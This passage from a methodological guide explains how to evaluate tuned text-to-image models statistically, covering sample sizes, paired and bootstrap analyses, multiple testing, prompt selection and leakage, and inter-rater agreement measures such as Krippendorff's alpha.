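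The formula counts only judgments with a winner. Lee found a median tie rate of 21% among language models on Chatbot Arena whose win rates were within ten points of 50%. At that rate, getting 780 decisive judgments takes about 990 comparisons. Counting ties as half wins doesn't avoid the extra comparisons, because it pulls the win rate towards 50% as well as reducing the noise.

Close contests are common with images too. Lee examined 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models in Pick-a-Pic, each with at least ten decisive votes, and 14.2% were within ten points of even. The median gap in that group was 4.5 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 1,300 judgments by the formula (the paper gives about 1,600). The estimate for each combination is rough, because ten votes have a margin of error of about 30 points and many of the votes on a prompt come from a single user.

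### How rankings change with the prompts

Otani and colleagues measured this instability. From the 1,000 COCO captions in their rating study, they drew 500 random samples at each of several smaller sizes and recalculated each generator's average for every sample. With few captions, the ranges of the averages overlapped so much that a different draw could easily reverse the ranking. Many of the papers they surveyed had tested fewer than 100 images per model.

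The paper gives two answers for how many prompts are enough. The account of the experiment puts it at more than 100, while the survey of earlier work cites the same experiment for more than 500. Both could be right, because the answer depends on the gap between the models. For average ratings, 80% power takes about

n ≈ 7.85 × s² / d²

prompts, where d is the gap between the two averages and s is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' ratings. Suppose s is 1.4 on the five-point scale. The closest pair on realism was CogView2 at 2.19 and GLIDE at 2.56, and separating them would take about 110 prompts. The closest pair on match to the caption was CogView2 at 3.55 and LAFITE at 3.73. That gap is about half as large, so it would take about 475.

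Some gaps are too small for any realistic test to detect. On PartiPrompts, LAFITE scored 3.48 for match to the prompt and CogView2 scored 3.49. With the same s, detecting this difference would take around 150,000 prompts, so Otani and colleagues unsurprisingly found no significant difference with 1,337.

*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) describes a test that appears to need far fewer prompts, which it generates in rounds of increasing difficulty. With the larger of two scorers, agreement with established benchmark rankings stopped improving after about 20 prompts. But by 48 prompts, the same scorer was giving 86% of images a score near zero, so the later prompts could hardly separate the models. The plateau is therefore not good evidence that 20 ordinary prompts would be enough, especially for telling a tuned model from its base model.

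### Reading the HPS v2 benchmark's error figures

Wu and colleagues considered DrawBench, with its 200 prompts, too small for stable scores, so their own benchmark has 800 prompts in each of four styles. They split each style into ten groups of 80, calculated a model's average HPS v2 score in each group, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the ten averages. The standard deviations range from 0.075 to 0.290 on their benchmark and from 0.43 to 0.85 on DrawBench.

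Group size may explain part of this contrast. If the DrawBench figures also come from ten groups, each group has only 20 prompts, which alone would double the standard deviation. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the DrawBench figure is three to nine times as large, depending on the style, so scores probably also vary more from prompt to prompt on DrawBench.

The published plus-or-minus figure is easy to misread as the uncertainty in the model's score. It describes how much one group of 80 varies, while the score averages ten groups, so the standard error is the published figure divided by √10, or about 3.16. On animation prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 27.26 ± 0.156 and the next model in the table, Stable Diffusion 2.0, scored 27.48 ± 0.174. Their standard errors are 0.049 and 0.055, and the standard error of the gap is

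√(0.049² + 0.055²) = 0.074.

The gap of 0.22 is 3.0 standard errors, which is above the threshold of about 2.1, so the two models do differ. The threshold is slightly higher than the usual 1.96 because ten groups give only a rough estimate of the spread. Someone who mistook the published figures for standard errors would get a ratio of 0.9 and conclude that the models might not differ.

The two highest-scoring models on the benchmark are harder to separate:

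| Style | Realistic Vision | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Gap | Standard error of gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 28.22 | 28.24 | 0.02 | 0.062 | 0.3 |
| Concept art | 27.53 | 27.60 | 0.07 | 0.040 | 1.8 |
| Painting | 27.56 | 27.59 | 0.03 | 0.052 | 0.6 |
| Photo | 27.75 | 27.99 | 0.24 | 0.105 | 2.3 |

Dreamlike Photoreal leads in every style, but only its lead in photos passes the threshold. Averaged over all four styles, its lead is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.035, a ratio of 2.6. This lead is probably real but tiny. If these scores are on the scale used in training, a lead of 0.09 predicts that people would choose Dreamlike Photoreal's image about 52% of the time.

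### Comparing models on the same prompts

These calculations treat the two models' scores as unrelated, although both models had the same prompts. Some prompts produce high scores from almost any generator, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt removes much of that shared variation. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. As with shared seeds, the difference between the two models' scores varies less when the scores are more closely correlated.

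Pairing the two models' scores by prompt can reduce the standard error considerably. In the FestDPO study, tuning raised SDXL-Turbo's mean PickScore by 0.23 on 500 prompts, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.46. If the tuned model's scores vary as much, an unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 0.092, so the gain is 2.5 standard errors. If the two models' scores also have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the paired standard error is 0.029, and the same gain is 7.9 standard errors.

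A head-to-head win rate is already paired, so the earlier tables apply to it directly. Pairing takes extra work when an evaluator compares average scores, or compares two tuned models' win rates against a common base. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes a paired t-test and the share of prompts on which one model scores higher. Both require each model's score on every prompt, which readers can't recover from published averages. A paired test of the top two models on the HPS v2 benchmark might well find clear differences in more than one style.

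### Several images from one prompt

Many evaluators generate several images per prompt or ask several people to judge each pair. With four seeds for each of 500 prompts there are 2,000 comparisons, but they contain less information than 2,000 comparisons on different prompts. If tuning has taught a model to draw violins, all four images of a stork playing a violin will probably benefit. When each of n prompts has m comparisons with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of independent comparisons is

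n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the 2,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. Adding more seeds for the same 500 prompts cannot raise that number above 500 / 0.3, or about 1,670.

Whether comparisons on the same prompt are treated as independent can decide whether a result is significant. On the HPS v2 prompts, the FestDPO model beat its base in 82.25% of comparisons, and its rival PSO did so in 77.70%. These percentages are consistent with 2,000 comparisons, four on each of 500 prompts. If all 2,000 are independent, the gap between the methods has a standard error of 1.3 points and is 3.6 times that error. If the four comparisons on each prompt always had the same result, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the gap only 1.8 times as large, which is not significant. The correct standard error is somewhere between these, and pairing the two methods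 by prompt would probably reduce it further.

Miller measured the effect on language-model tests that ask related questions in groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that allowed for the groups was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the naive one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

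When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, the evaluator can make the correction by averaging the results for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages, with the number of prompts as n.

Lee found that accounting for repeated prompts barely changed Chatbot Arena results. But nearly every vote between a given pair of models in that data used a different prompt, so the finding doesn't apply to a fixed list of prompts with several seeds or raters for each.

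Extra images per prompt still reduce the noise, but only to a limit. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. A second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Adding prompts has no such limit, although the best way to split a budget between prompts and images also depends on what the raters cost.

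### The bootstrap over prompts

The formulas above are enough for an average or a win rate. For medians, ranks and weighted scores, evaluators often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test's prompts. If the test has 500 prompts, the bootstrap draws 500 from that list at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It recalculates the result on the new list and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these results form the 95% confidence interval. Every image and judgment must stay with its prompt, because resampling them separately would treat results from the same prompt as independent.

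All the models also have to use the same draw of prompts. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes this procedure for ranking language models. Each draw produces a new ranking of all the models, and the share of draws in which a model keeps its place shows how secure its rank is.

Even a large benchmark can fail to show which model is best. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation*, tested 13 image generators on 6,573 prompts and drew 2,000 bootstrap samples. They could separate 68 of the 78 pairs of models. But the top two English scores were 89.48 for FLUX.2-dev and 89.43 for ERNIE-Image, and FLUX.2-dev came first in only 55.2% of the samples, which gives little basis for ranking it above ERNIE-Image.

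The number of independent prompts or scenes matters more than the number of facts checked in them. *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators kept four facts correct as the surrounding text in an image grew longer. Each generator had to reproduce 192 facts, but these came from only 12 scenes. Accuracy fell by 22.9 points for the generator Boogu, and resampling whole scenes gave an interval from 4.4 to 40.8, so the loss is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

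A bootstrap over prompts doesn't cover every source of error. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), a study of models that rewrite image prompts, the new method kept its rank against the strongest alternative in about 91% of bootstrap draws on two measures. The paper notes that its intervals leave out errors in the automatic scorers. A scorer that wrongly favours saturated colours on every prompt will do so in every draw, so the interval can be narrow even when the conclusion is wrong.

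### Running many tests and reporting the best

A 5% false-positive risk applies to one test. If 20 independent tests compare models that are really equal, the chance of at least one significant difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Half of these false positives would favour the base model. The chance of at least one favouring the tuned model is still 40%, so a single good result is unconvincing.

The usual procedure produces this many tests even when no one is searching for a good result. It compares each pair of models using five scorers on three prompt sets, which gives 15 win rates. If these are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 54%. Scorers tend to agree with one another, which lowers the risk. If all five always agreed, there would in effect be one test per prompt set, and the chance would be 14%. Trying ten checkpoints in the same way makes 150 comparisons.

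Picking the best checkpoint inflates the win rate more when the prompt set is small. If 20 tuned models are exactly as good as their base, the highest win rate among them will average about 59% when each is tested on its own 100 prompts, and about 54% when each is tested on its own 500.

The simplest protection is to choose one model, prompt set, scorer and baseline before seeing any results, and label everything else exploratory. When several tests matter, an analyst can correct for their number. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that offers two such corrections and applies them to every comparison an analyst runs, including any that may be left out of the paper. Holm's method sorts the p-values (the chance of a gap at least as large if the models were equal) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until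 one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant.

Under Holm's method, no single style shows a reliable difference between Realistic Vision and Dreamlike Photoreal in the HPS v2 comparison. The photo gap has the smallest of the four p-values, about 0.035, which would pass as a single test but is above the 0.0125 that Holm's method requires here. The average over the four styles would pass if the evaluator had chosen it in advance as the only test. An evaluator who turned to it after finding no reliable difference in the separate styles would have run five tests.

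### What 50 or 100 prompts can show

Small studies can detect large effects. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports that tuning an image generator to render text raised its share of correct images from 32.8% to 57.5% on 200 prompts. Even with one image per prompt and no pairing, the margin of error on that 24.7-point gain would be about 9 points, and 100 prompts would still have been enough to detect it. The main remaining doubt is whether the automatic text reader that made all the judgments read the images correctly.

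Pairing and repeated outputs can make a small set more informative. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) compares ways of making a model describe images under set constraints, using 100 images and 800 outputs per method. One gain of 24.5 points was clear, with an interval from 20.4 to 28.6. Another gain of 3.1 points had an interval from 0.4 to 5.9, so the true difference could be close to zero.

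Margins of error are often wider with human judges. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports a study in which 107 people chose among answers from language models trained in four ways. The new method's answer was chosen by 39.1%, with a margin of error of 9.2 points. This is clearly above the 25% expected by chance, but showing that the new method beat the runner-up would require a test of the gap between those two.

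Evaluators can also use a small study to reject a bad model early. When Ban and colleagues tuned Ideogram-4 mainly on Arena's reward model, an AI judge preferred the tuned model to the base model in only 26.6% of comparisons. On 50 prompts, the same win rate would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, which still puts it below 50%, so the evaluator could have rejected the model without running the other prompts.

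Specific faults are even easier to find. If a tuned model adds garbled text to 5% of its images, 50 prompts have a 92% chance of producing at least one example, and 100 prompts have a 99% chance. Finding no faults is weaker evidence, because after 100 images without one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 11% of requests for four images would include at least one faulty image.

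## Which prompts the result speaks for

Suppose a tuned model wins 70% of comparisons on portraits and 40% on scenes with several objects. If portraits make up 60% of the prompts, its overall win rate is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%.

If they make up only 20%, it is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%.

Testing 10,000 prompts in the first mix would give 58% with a margin of error of about one point. A company whose customers mostly ask for complicated scenes could rely on that precise figure and adopt the worse model.

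Portraits and scenes are strata, meaning groups of prompts that an evaluator analyses separately. A user who has the win rate for each stratum can calculate the overall win rate for a different mix of prompts by multiplying each rate by that stratum's share and adding the products. In this example, the tuned model wins half of its comparisons when a third of the prompts are portraits, so a user choosing between the models only needs to know whether portraits make up more or less than a third of their own prompts.

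Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt the test left out. It also increases the error when a small stratum gets a large weight, and it assumes that the portraits in the test resemble the ones people will request.

### Captions, user requests and ability tests

COCO captions are mostly about people and objects in everyday settings. The instructions for HPD v2's raters include a prompt typical of this style, "A pair of skis standing up against a gate". Kirstain and colleagues argue that people mostly use image generators for fiction, which a camera can't capture, and recommend testing on Pick-a-Pic prompts instead of, or at least alongside, COCO captions. COCO is still a reasonable choice for a claim about ordinary photographs.

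Prompts from real users are closer to what people want, but they come from a particular group at a particular time. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.8 million distinct prompts from the official Stable Diffusion Discord server. One reads "a keeshond puppy, watercolor painting by jean-baptiste monge, muted colors". The users had access to the model before its public release, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they were AI art enthusiasts whose prompts may not represent those of novices or of specialists such as doctors. About 98.3% of the prompts are in English. Many are lists of keywords separated by commas, which were less common among users of DALL·E 2 and Midjourney.

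Each of Pick-a-Pic's test prompts comes from a different user, so someone who tried the app once counts as much as someone who used it every day. The test set therefore represents the app's users better than it represents all the prompts they submitted.

Researchers designed DrawBench and PartiPrompts to test particular abilities. DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories, including simple colour tests such as "A red colored dog", misspellings, rare words and text rendering. *Follow the Flow* (2025) left out the misspelling, rare-word and text categories and kept 134 prompts, so those three seem to make up about a third of the set. PartiPrompts includes a prompt for a stork playing a violin. Such sets are useful for finding what a model can't do, but their average scores are harder to interpret because each ability's weight depends on how many prompts the designers wrote for it, not on how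 often people need it.

### Repeated prompts and style words

Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the instances in Pick-a-Pic use prompts that occur more than 50 times, although these make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. In the first version of the dataset, roughly 1,760 prompts have about 115 pairs each, while the others have about 11 each. A random sample of test pairs would therefore give a typical repeated prompt about 11 times the weight of a typical other prompt. The official test set avoids this by taking one pair per prompt, and evaluators who draw their own sample should do the same. Repetition also isn't good evidence that many users want a prompt, because the app adds a pair each time the same user clicks again.

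DiffusionDB's prompts are skewed in their wording. Wu and colleagues found "artstation", the name of a site where digital artists show their work, in 28.5% of the prompts, and the name of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski in about 15.0%. Users added such words because they seemed to produce more detailed images. The words work only if a generator's training captions included them, so a test with many of these words can favour one generator over another for reasons that have little to do with quality.

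A tuned model and its base were usually trained on the same captions, which makes comparing them fairer, but style words in the prompts may still affect the result. If tuning mainly makes images more polished and detailed, it may add less when the prompt already specifies those qualities. The win rate on DiffusionDB's original prompts could then understate the gain for someone who writes plain prompts. Running both models on the same requests with and without the style words would test this.

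### What ChatGPT's rewriting fixed and removed

To reduce this skew in HPD v2, Wu and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to remove modifiers "that have nothing to do with the main content". They gave resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, authors and online platforms as examples. They cleaned the benchmark's 3,200 prompts in the same way.

Rewriting the prompts made artist and platform names less common and removed many contradictions, such as a request for an image of the goddess Isis that was both a Renaissance oil painting and hyper-realistic.

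It also removed things that users had asked for. One original prompt named the actor Robert Redford and the Star Wars character Jacen Solo. The rewritten version dropped Redford but kept Solo, the sad expression, the biomechanical suit and the request for a digital painting. The rewritten Isis prompt dropped the request for an oil painting, so a rater who saw only that version would have no reason to mark down a photograph.

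Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have introduced bias, although they didn't find a pattern of it. Results on these prompts apply to short, tidy descriptions of subjects that early Stable Diffusion users liked. To make a claim about real use, an evaluator should keep the original wording, including any contradictions, for at least part of the test, because a product has to respond to contradictory prompts too.

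Evaluators also have to choose how to weight the benchmark's four styles. The styles are equal in size, so a simple average gives animation, concept art and painting three quarters of the weight combined. The photo prompts are COCO captions, so the benchmark has almost no user-written requests for photographs.

### Uses that the standard sets miss

Wu and colleagues also say that their prompts overlook logos and graphic design, and that people judge such work by different criteria. A logo has to be legible and distinctive, so a more dramatic or detailed image may well be a worse logo. According to *DOGS* (2026), which describes a system for writing logo prompts, even the strongest generators fall far short of professional standards in this area.

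*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, gives a better idea of what else is missing. It used an automatic, privacy-preserving method to group 2.1 million image-related Gemini conversations from early 2026. The groups include restaurant menus, business cards, event flyers, product shots on white backgrounds, worksheets, chemical structures and floor plans. Marketing requests often specified the exact text to appear in the image. Lighting was among the things people most often specified for marketing, architectural and product images, but ChatGPT was instructed to remove it from the prompts in HPD v2.

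These groups can't be used to weight a general evaluation. Tucker-Ray and colleagues chose five categories, dropped conversations with an unclear purpose, and kept only the recreational groups that matched known social media trends. Their data shows that a use exists, but not what share of all image requests it makes up. Many of the conversations also involved editing an uploaded picture, which no list of text prompts can test.

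*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) analysed 20,840 prompts from a commercial image platform and found them much more varied than existing benchmarks suggest. Some required knowing exactly what a game character wears, and others required facts such as the dates and founders in a timeline of China's dynasties. A rater who doesn't know the facts may prefer the more attractive of two wrong timelines.

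Newer test sets cover more of these uses. *UniGenBench++* (2025) has a design theme covering logos, icons, posters, advertising and app interfaces, and HPD v3 has design and product categories. Researchers wrote or sorted these prompts for broad coverage, so average scores still need reweighting to reflect results for any particular group of users.

### How much results vary between strata

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) show how much detail an average can leave out. They used the 553 GenEval prompts to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO tuning, and counted an image as correct only if it met every requirement.

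| Skill | Prompts | Base model correct | Tuned model correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| Two objects | 99 | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| Counting | 80 | 55% | 94% | 39 |
| Colours | 94 | 71% | 89% | 18 |
| Spatial relations | 100 | 16% | 94% | 78 |
| Colours on two objects | 100 | 37% | 79% | 42 |

The overall gain was 41 points. Without the spatial prompts, it would have been about 32, and for someone who only asks for single objects, it would be 14.

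Zhang and Liu also calculated how many images the base model must generate for at least one to be correct as often as a single image from the tuned model. The figure for the whole benchmark was 31, which isn't typical of any one skill. The base model needed between 4 and 10 images for five of the skills, and even 128 weren't enough for spatial relations. A user who wants a single object could therefore generate four images with the base model and pick the best, but one who wants a cup to the left of an umbrella needs the tuned model.

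The choice between two generators can also depend on the prompt category. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) scored 11 generators on 1,000 prompts from each of HPD v3's 12 categories. KOLORS had a higher average than FLUX.1-dev, 10.55 against 10.43, and led by 0.48 on design. But FLUX.1-dev led by 0.31 on products, so an online shop might reasonably choose it despite the lower average. The scores come from the HPSv3 reward model, so the shop would still need to check them with human raters.

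### Keeping only the prompts that raters agree on

Some prompts are hard to judge, and removing them makes results more consistent. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. They resampled one set from existing datasets and built the other, mostly with a language model, around 12 skills. People rated how well images from four generators matched the prompts, using an overall scale, word-by-word marking and lists of questions.

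For each generator and rating method, Wiles and colleagues kept the prompts on which raters' disagreement was less than half the largest disagreement for that generator and method. A prompt had to pass for every generator and all three methods. They also dropped prompts that raters had marked only "unsure" on the overall scale. This left 531 "reliable" prompts from the resampled set and 725 from the skills set.

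The filter made the rating methods agree more often about which generator was better. It had less effect on a fourth method, side-by-side comparison, which hadn't been used to select the prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters using that method rose from 0.45 to 0.47 on the resampled set and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the skills set.

Dropping prompts that raters disagree on makes the test narrower. Wiles and colleagues give "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" and "a futuristic sculpture" as examples of such prompts. The first is hard for raters who don't know the Scottish drink, and the second is a matter of taste. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining prompts may be easier, but brand-name products and open-ended creative requests are common in real use. For a specialised prompt, finding raters who know the subject is better than dropping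 the prompt.

Filtering prompts by raters' agreement on the images being compared can also inflate a win rate. Suppose raters agree on 40 of 100 prompts and prefer the tuned model on 30 of those, and they split evenly on the other 60. The tuned model wins 60% overall, but 75% on the prompts where raters agreed. To get a reliable subset, an evaluator should choose prompts by raters' agreement on images from other generators, and report the result on the full set as well.

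The choice between the two prompt sets affected the comparison between models even without filtering. With word-by-word marking, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL scored almost the same on the resampled prompts, 0.86 and 0.87, but 0.61 and 0.80 on the skills prompts. An evaluator who had used only the resampled set could have concluded that the newer model, SDXL, was hardly better at following prompts.

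### What harder prompts reveal

When both models meet nearly all of a prompt's requirements, the test can't show which is better at following instructions. Ban and colleagues avoided this problem in Arena-T2I Hard by choosing very long prompts with many requirements. The 11 leading generators on their leaderboard met between 89% and 97% of the requirements on the older DPG-Bench, but between 52% and 86% on Arena-T2I Hard.

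The harder prompts also separate tuned models more clearly. The table gives the percentage of requirements met by two base models and by versions tuned on different rewards, according to the same AI judge.

| Reward used in tuning | SD 3.5 Medium, DPG-Bench | SD 3.5 Medium, Hard | FLUX.1-dev, DPG-Bench | FLUX.1-dev, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 89.4 | 32.8 | 90.2 | 44.6 |
| PickScore | 89.4 | 35.3 | 91.9 | 46.3 |
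| ImageReward | 89.4 | 33.1 | 91.0 | 42.5 |
| HPS v3 | 87.5 | 28.1 | 90.9 | 46.8 |
| PickScore and checklist | 91.5 | 40.5 | 93.5 | 52.9 |

Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPS v3 lowered its score by 1.9 points on DPG-Bench and by 4.7 on Arena-T2I Hard. Tuning FLUX.1-dev with ImageReward as the reward improved its score slightly on DPG-Bench but lowered it on Arena-T2I Hard. That reversal is small enough to be noise on 310 prompts, but it shows that a small gain on a nearly saturated benchmark is weak evidence of improvement on harder requests.

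The difficult prompts in Arena-T2I Hard are much longer than typical ones, averaging about 2,500 characters compared with about 600 in a random sample of 10,000 from the same site. To assess everyday use, Ban and colleagues therefore tested the tuned models on another 1,000 randomly sampled prompts, with an AI judge choosing the better image overall. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on ImageReward won only 32.8% of comparisons with its base, although the two had scored almost the same on Arena-T2I Hard. The tests differ in what they measure as well as in their prompts, and an image can meet as many requirements as another but look worse.

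Ban and colleagues removed unsafe, private, non-English and duplicate prompts before drawing their random sample. Their result therefore describes distinct English prompts from people who visit a voting site, and a prompt that a hundred visitors typed word for word counts once. They call the result an unbiased estimate for real-world prompts, and although it comes closer to that than most results do, the filtering means it doesn't represent all such prompts.

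### Prompt leakage

A model may do well on a test because it was tuned on the same prompts, which is known as leakage. Keeping identical prompts out of the tuning data is necessary but often not enough.

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports a fuller check for overlap between training and benchmark prompts. No training prompt exactly matched a benchmark prompt, even after standardising the text. The paper also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. With a threshold of 0.8, 123 of GenEval's 553 prompts had a near-duplicate in one training set, usually with a colour or spatial relation swapped. For 73% of the GenEval prompts, that training set had a prompt with exactly the same objects.

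Word overlap works poorly on very short prompts. "A cup left of an umbrella" and "an umbrella left of a cup" have an overlap of 1, although they describe opposite arrangements. Changing only "left" to "right" in the first prompt gives an overlap with the original of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the threshold. An evaluator should therefore read the closest matches as well as count them.

The same paper also used a text encoder to convert each prompt into numbers, then compared these to find the training prompt most similar to each benchmark prompt. As a baseline, it measured the similarity between two random halves of the benchmark. If a training set is as similar to the benchmark as the two halves are to each other, the benchmark measures performance on familiar kinds of prompt, even if no prompts are duplicated.

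Familiarity matters because tuning doesn't help all prompts at the same rate. The model that Zhang and Liu tested was tuned on 33,199 distinct prompts. None were official GenEval prompts, but 62% involved spatial relations, the skill with the largest gain. In their own training runs, Zhang and Liu kept 20 kinds of object out of the training prompts. The model began to solve spatial prompts that the base model had always failed, first with objects from the training prompts, then later and more slowly with the held-out objects.

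Datasets with different names can share prompts. HPD v2, the ImageReward data, MHP and Gecko's resampled set all draw on DiffusionDB, and HPD v3 reuses HPD v2's prompts. A developer who tunes on one dataset and tests on another has to compare the text of their prompts to check for overlap.

### Choosing prompts for an evaluation

The following procedure applies these points to an image service for small businesses that want flyers, product photos and logos.

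1. Define the target population before generating any images, for example "new image requests in English from small businesses". Decide whether each request, each distinct prompt or each user should count equally.
2. Collect recent prompts from that population in their original wording. Record how many you remove and why, since every filter narrows the claim.
3. Sort the prompts into strata by what the user wants, and estimate each stratum's share of real requests. Suppose flyers make up 50%, product photos 30% and logos 20%.
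4. Sample enough prompts from every stratum to give it a useful margin of error of its own. This usually means taking more logos than their 20% share would suggest.
5. Set these prompts aside before tuning starts. Don't use them to train a reward model, adjust settings or choose a checkpoint.
6. Search all the training prompts for exact matches, high word overlap and close meaning. If near-duplicates remain in the test, report the result with and without them.
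7. Report the win rate for each stratum, followed by the weighted total and the shares behind it. If the tuned model wins 65% on flyers, 60% on product photos and 35% on logos, the total is 57.5%, and customers who mainly want logos should keep the base model.

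## Who judges the images and how far they agree

Two people comparing the same pair of flyers may choose differently because one misread the prompt or because they like different things. A win rate therefore depends on the raters as well as the prompts. To interpret it, a reader needs to know who the raters were, how many judged each image and how often they agreed.

### Kinds of rater

The person who wrote a prompt knows things the prompt leaves out, such as whether a dragon is meant for a children's book. This is one reason outsiders often disagreed with the choices Pick-a-Pic's users made for their own prompts. Prompt writers are the best judges of whether an image suits its purpose, but each prompt usually has only one writer, so an evaluator can't measure agreement between writers and can check for carelessness only by showing the same person the same images again.

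Crowd workers are fast and cheap. Otani and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, for their study of 1,000 COCO captions. In 30 hours, 148 workers completed 15,000 rating tasks at five cents each, or $750 in total. The median task took 18 seconds. Workers who hurry earn more per hour, and the researchers noticed many submissions that seemed to come from automation tools.

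Trained annotators cost more but are easier to supervise. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues gave their labelers an orientation and written guidance. Checkers repeated at least 10% of the tasks and compared their answers with each labeler's top choice. In the guidance, labelers were told to base their rankings on both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which can conflict when a labeler dislikes anime but knows that most users will enjoy it. Of the 57 contractors, including the checkers, 50 were under 35, so HPD v2 provides little evidence of what older people like.

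The word "expert" needs checking, because it often means only that the raters were trained for the task. *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its raters as experts. They were researchers from the team and people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants. Professional designers would be better judges of whether a logo is usable, but not necessarily of what ordinary users prefer.

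Authors know the task best, but they also know which result they are hoping for.

### When the only rater is an author

In an August 2026 study, Han and colleagues compared images from their own tuning method with images from FlowDPO and other baselines on 30 prompts, and found that human judgments generally favoured their method on visual quality. They call this a human evaluation in the main text, but explain in an appendix that one of the authors made all the judgments, with one label per comparison.

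They disclose much of their method well. They give the exact instructions, allow ties, and ask about text accuracy and visual quality separately. However, they do not say in the protocol whether the interface hid which method made each image or shuffled the images' positions.

Han and colleagues describe the FlowDPO images as visibly degraded, so an author who had already looked at many of them could probably recognize the method even with the names hidden. Having only one rater also makes it impossible to measure agreement between raters. With 30 prompts, a win rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

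Authors' own inspection of the images is useful for finding faults, because authors know where to look, but it is weak evidence of what people prefer. Authors should therefore report who judged the images alongside the result. They should also state how many people judged each comparison, what the judges were asked, how ties were handled and whether the judges could tell which model made each image.

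Most papers have disclosed far less. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from the main computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of images or prompts they tested, 11 gave the number of raters, and 4 gave the number of ratings per image. Three reported what they paid raters, and none reported how far the raters agreed. The survey predates most work on preference tuning, so it does not measure current practice.

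### Raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two people who pick between two images by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when raters always agree, about 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. An analyst calculates the disagreement expected by chance by pooling all the answers and finding how often two drawn at random would differ.

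Suppose two raters each compare a tuned model with its base on ten prompts. Both choose the tuned image on eight prompts. On the ninth only the first rater chooses it, and on the tenth only the second does. Raw agreement is 80%, so observed disagreement is 0.2. The 20 answers include 18 for the tuned model and 2 for the base, and the chance that two of them differ is

2 × (18/20) × (2/19) = 0.189.

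Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.189, or −0.06, which looks terrible for two people who agreed on eight prompts out of ten.

Now suppose the analyst records the same choices as "left" or "right". If the tuned image was on the left for half of the eight agreed prompts, the pool has ten answers of each kind. The expected disagreement rises to 0.526 and alpha to 0.62.

Both values are correct. The raters don't agree on which prompts the tuned model loses, which is what the first value measures, but they mostly agree on which of two images is better, which is what the second measures. A paper that reports alpha for paired comparisons should therefore explain how the answers were coded and also give raw agreement.

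For rating scales, alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. One common version squares the difference between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Fleiss' kappa, another common measure, treats all disagreements the same. Ku and colleagues reported both measures and expected alpha to be higher because their raters used an ordered scale of 0, 0.5 and 1.

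### Close rivals produce the least agreement

Wu and colleagues found that two raters agreed on 78.1% of image pairs in the HPD v2 test set, but agreement depended heavily on which generators made the images.

| Images compared | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
| DALL·E 2 and GLIDE | 91.5% |
| DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 66.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8% |
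| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 65.2% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |

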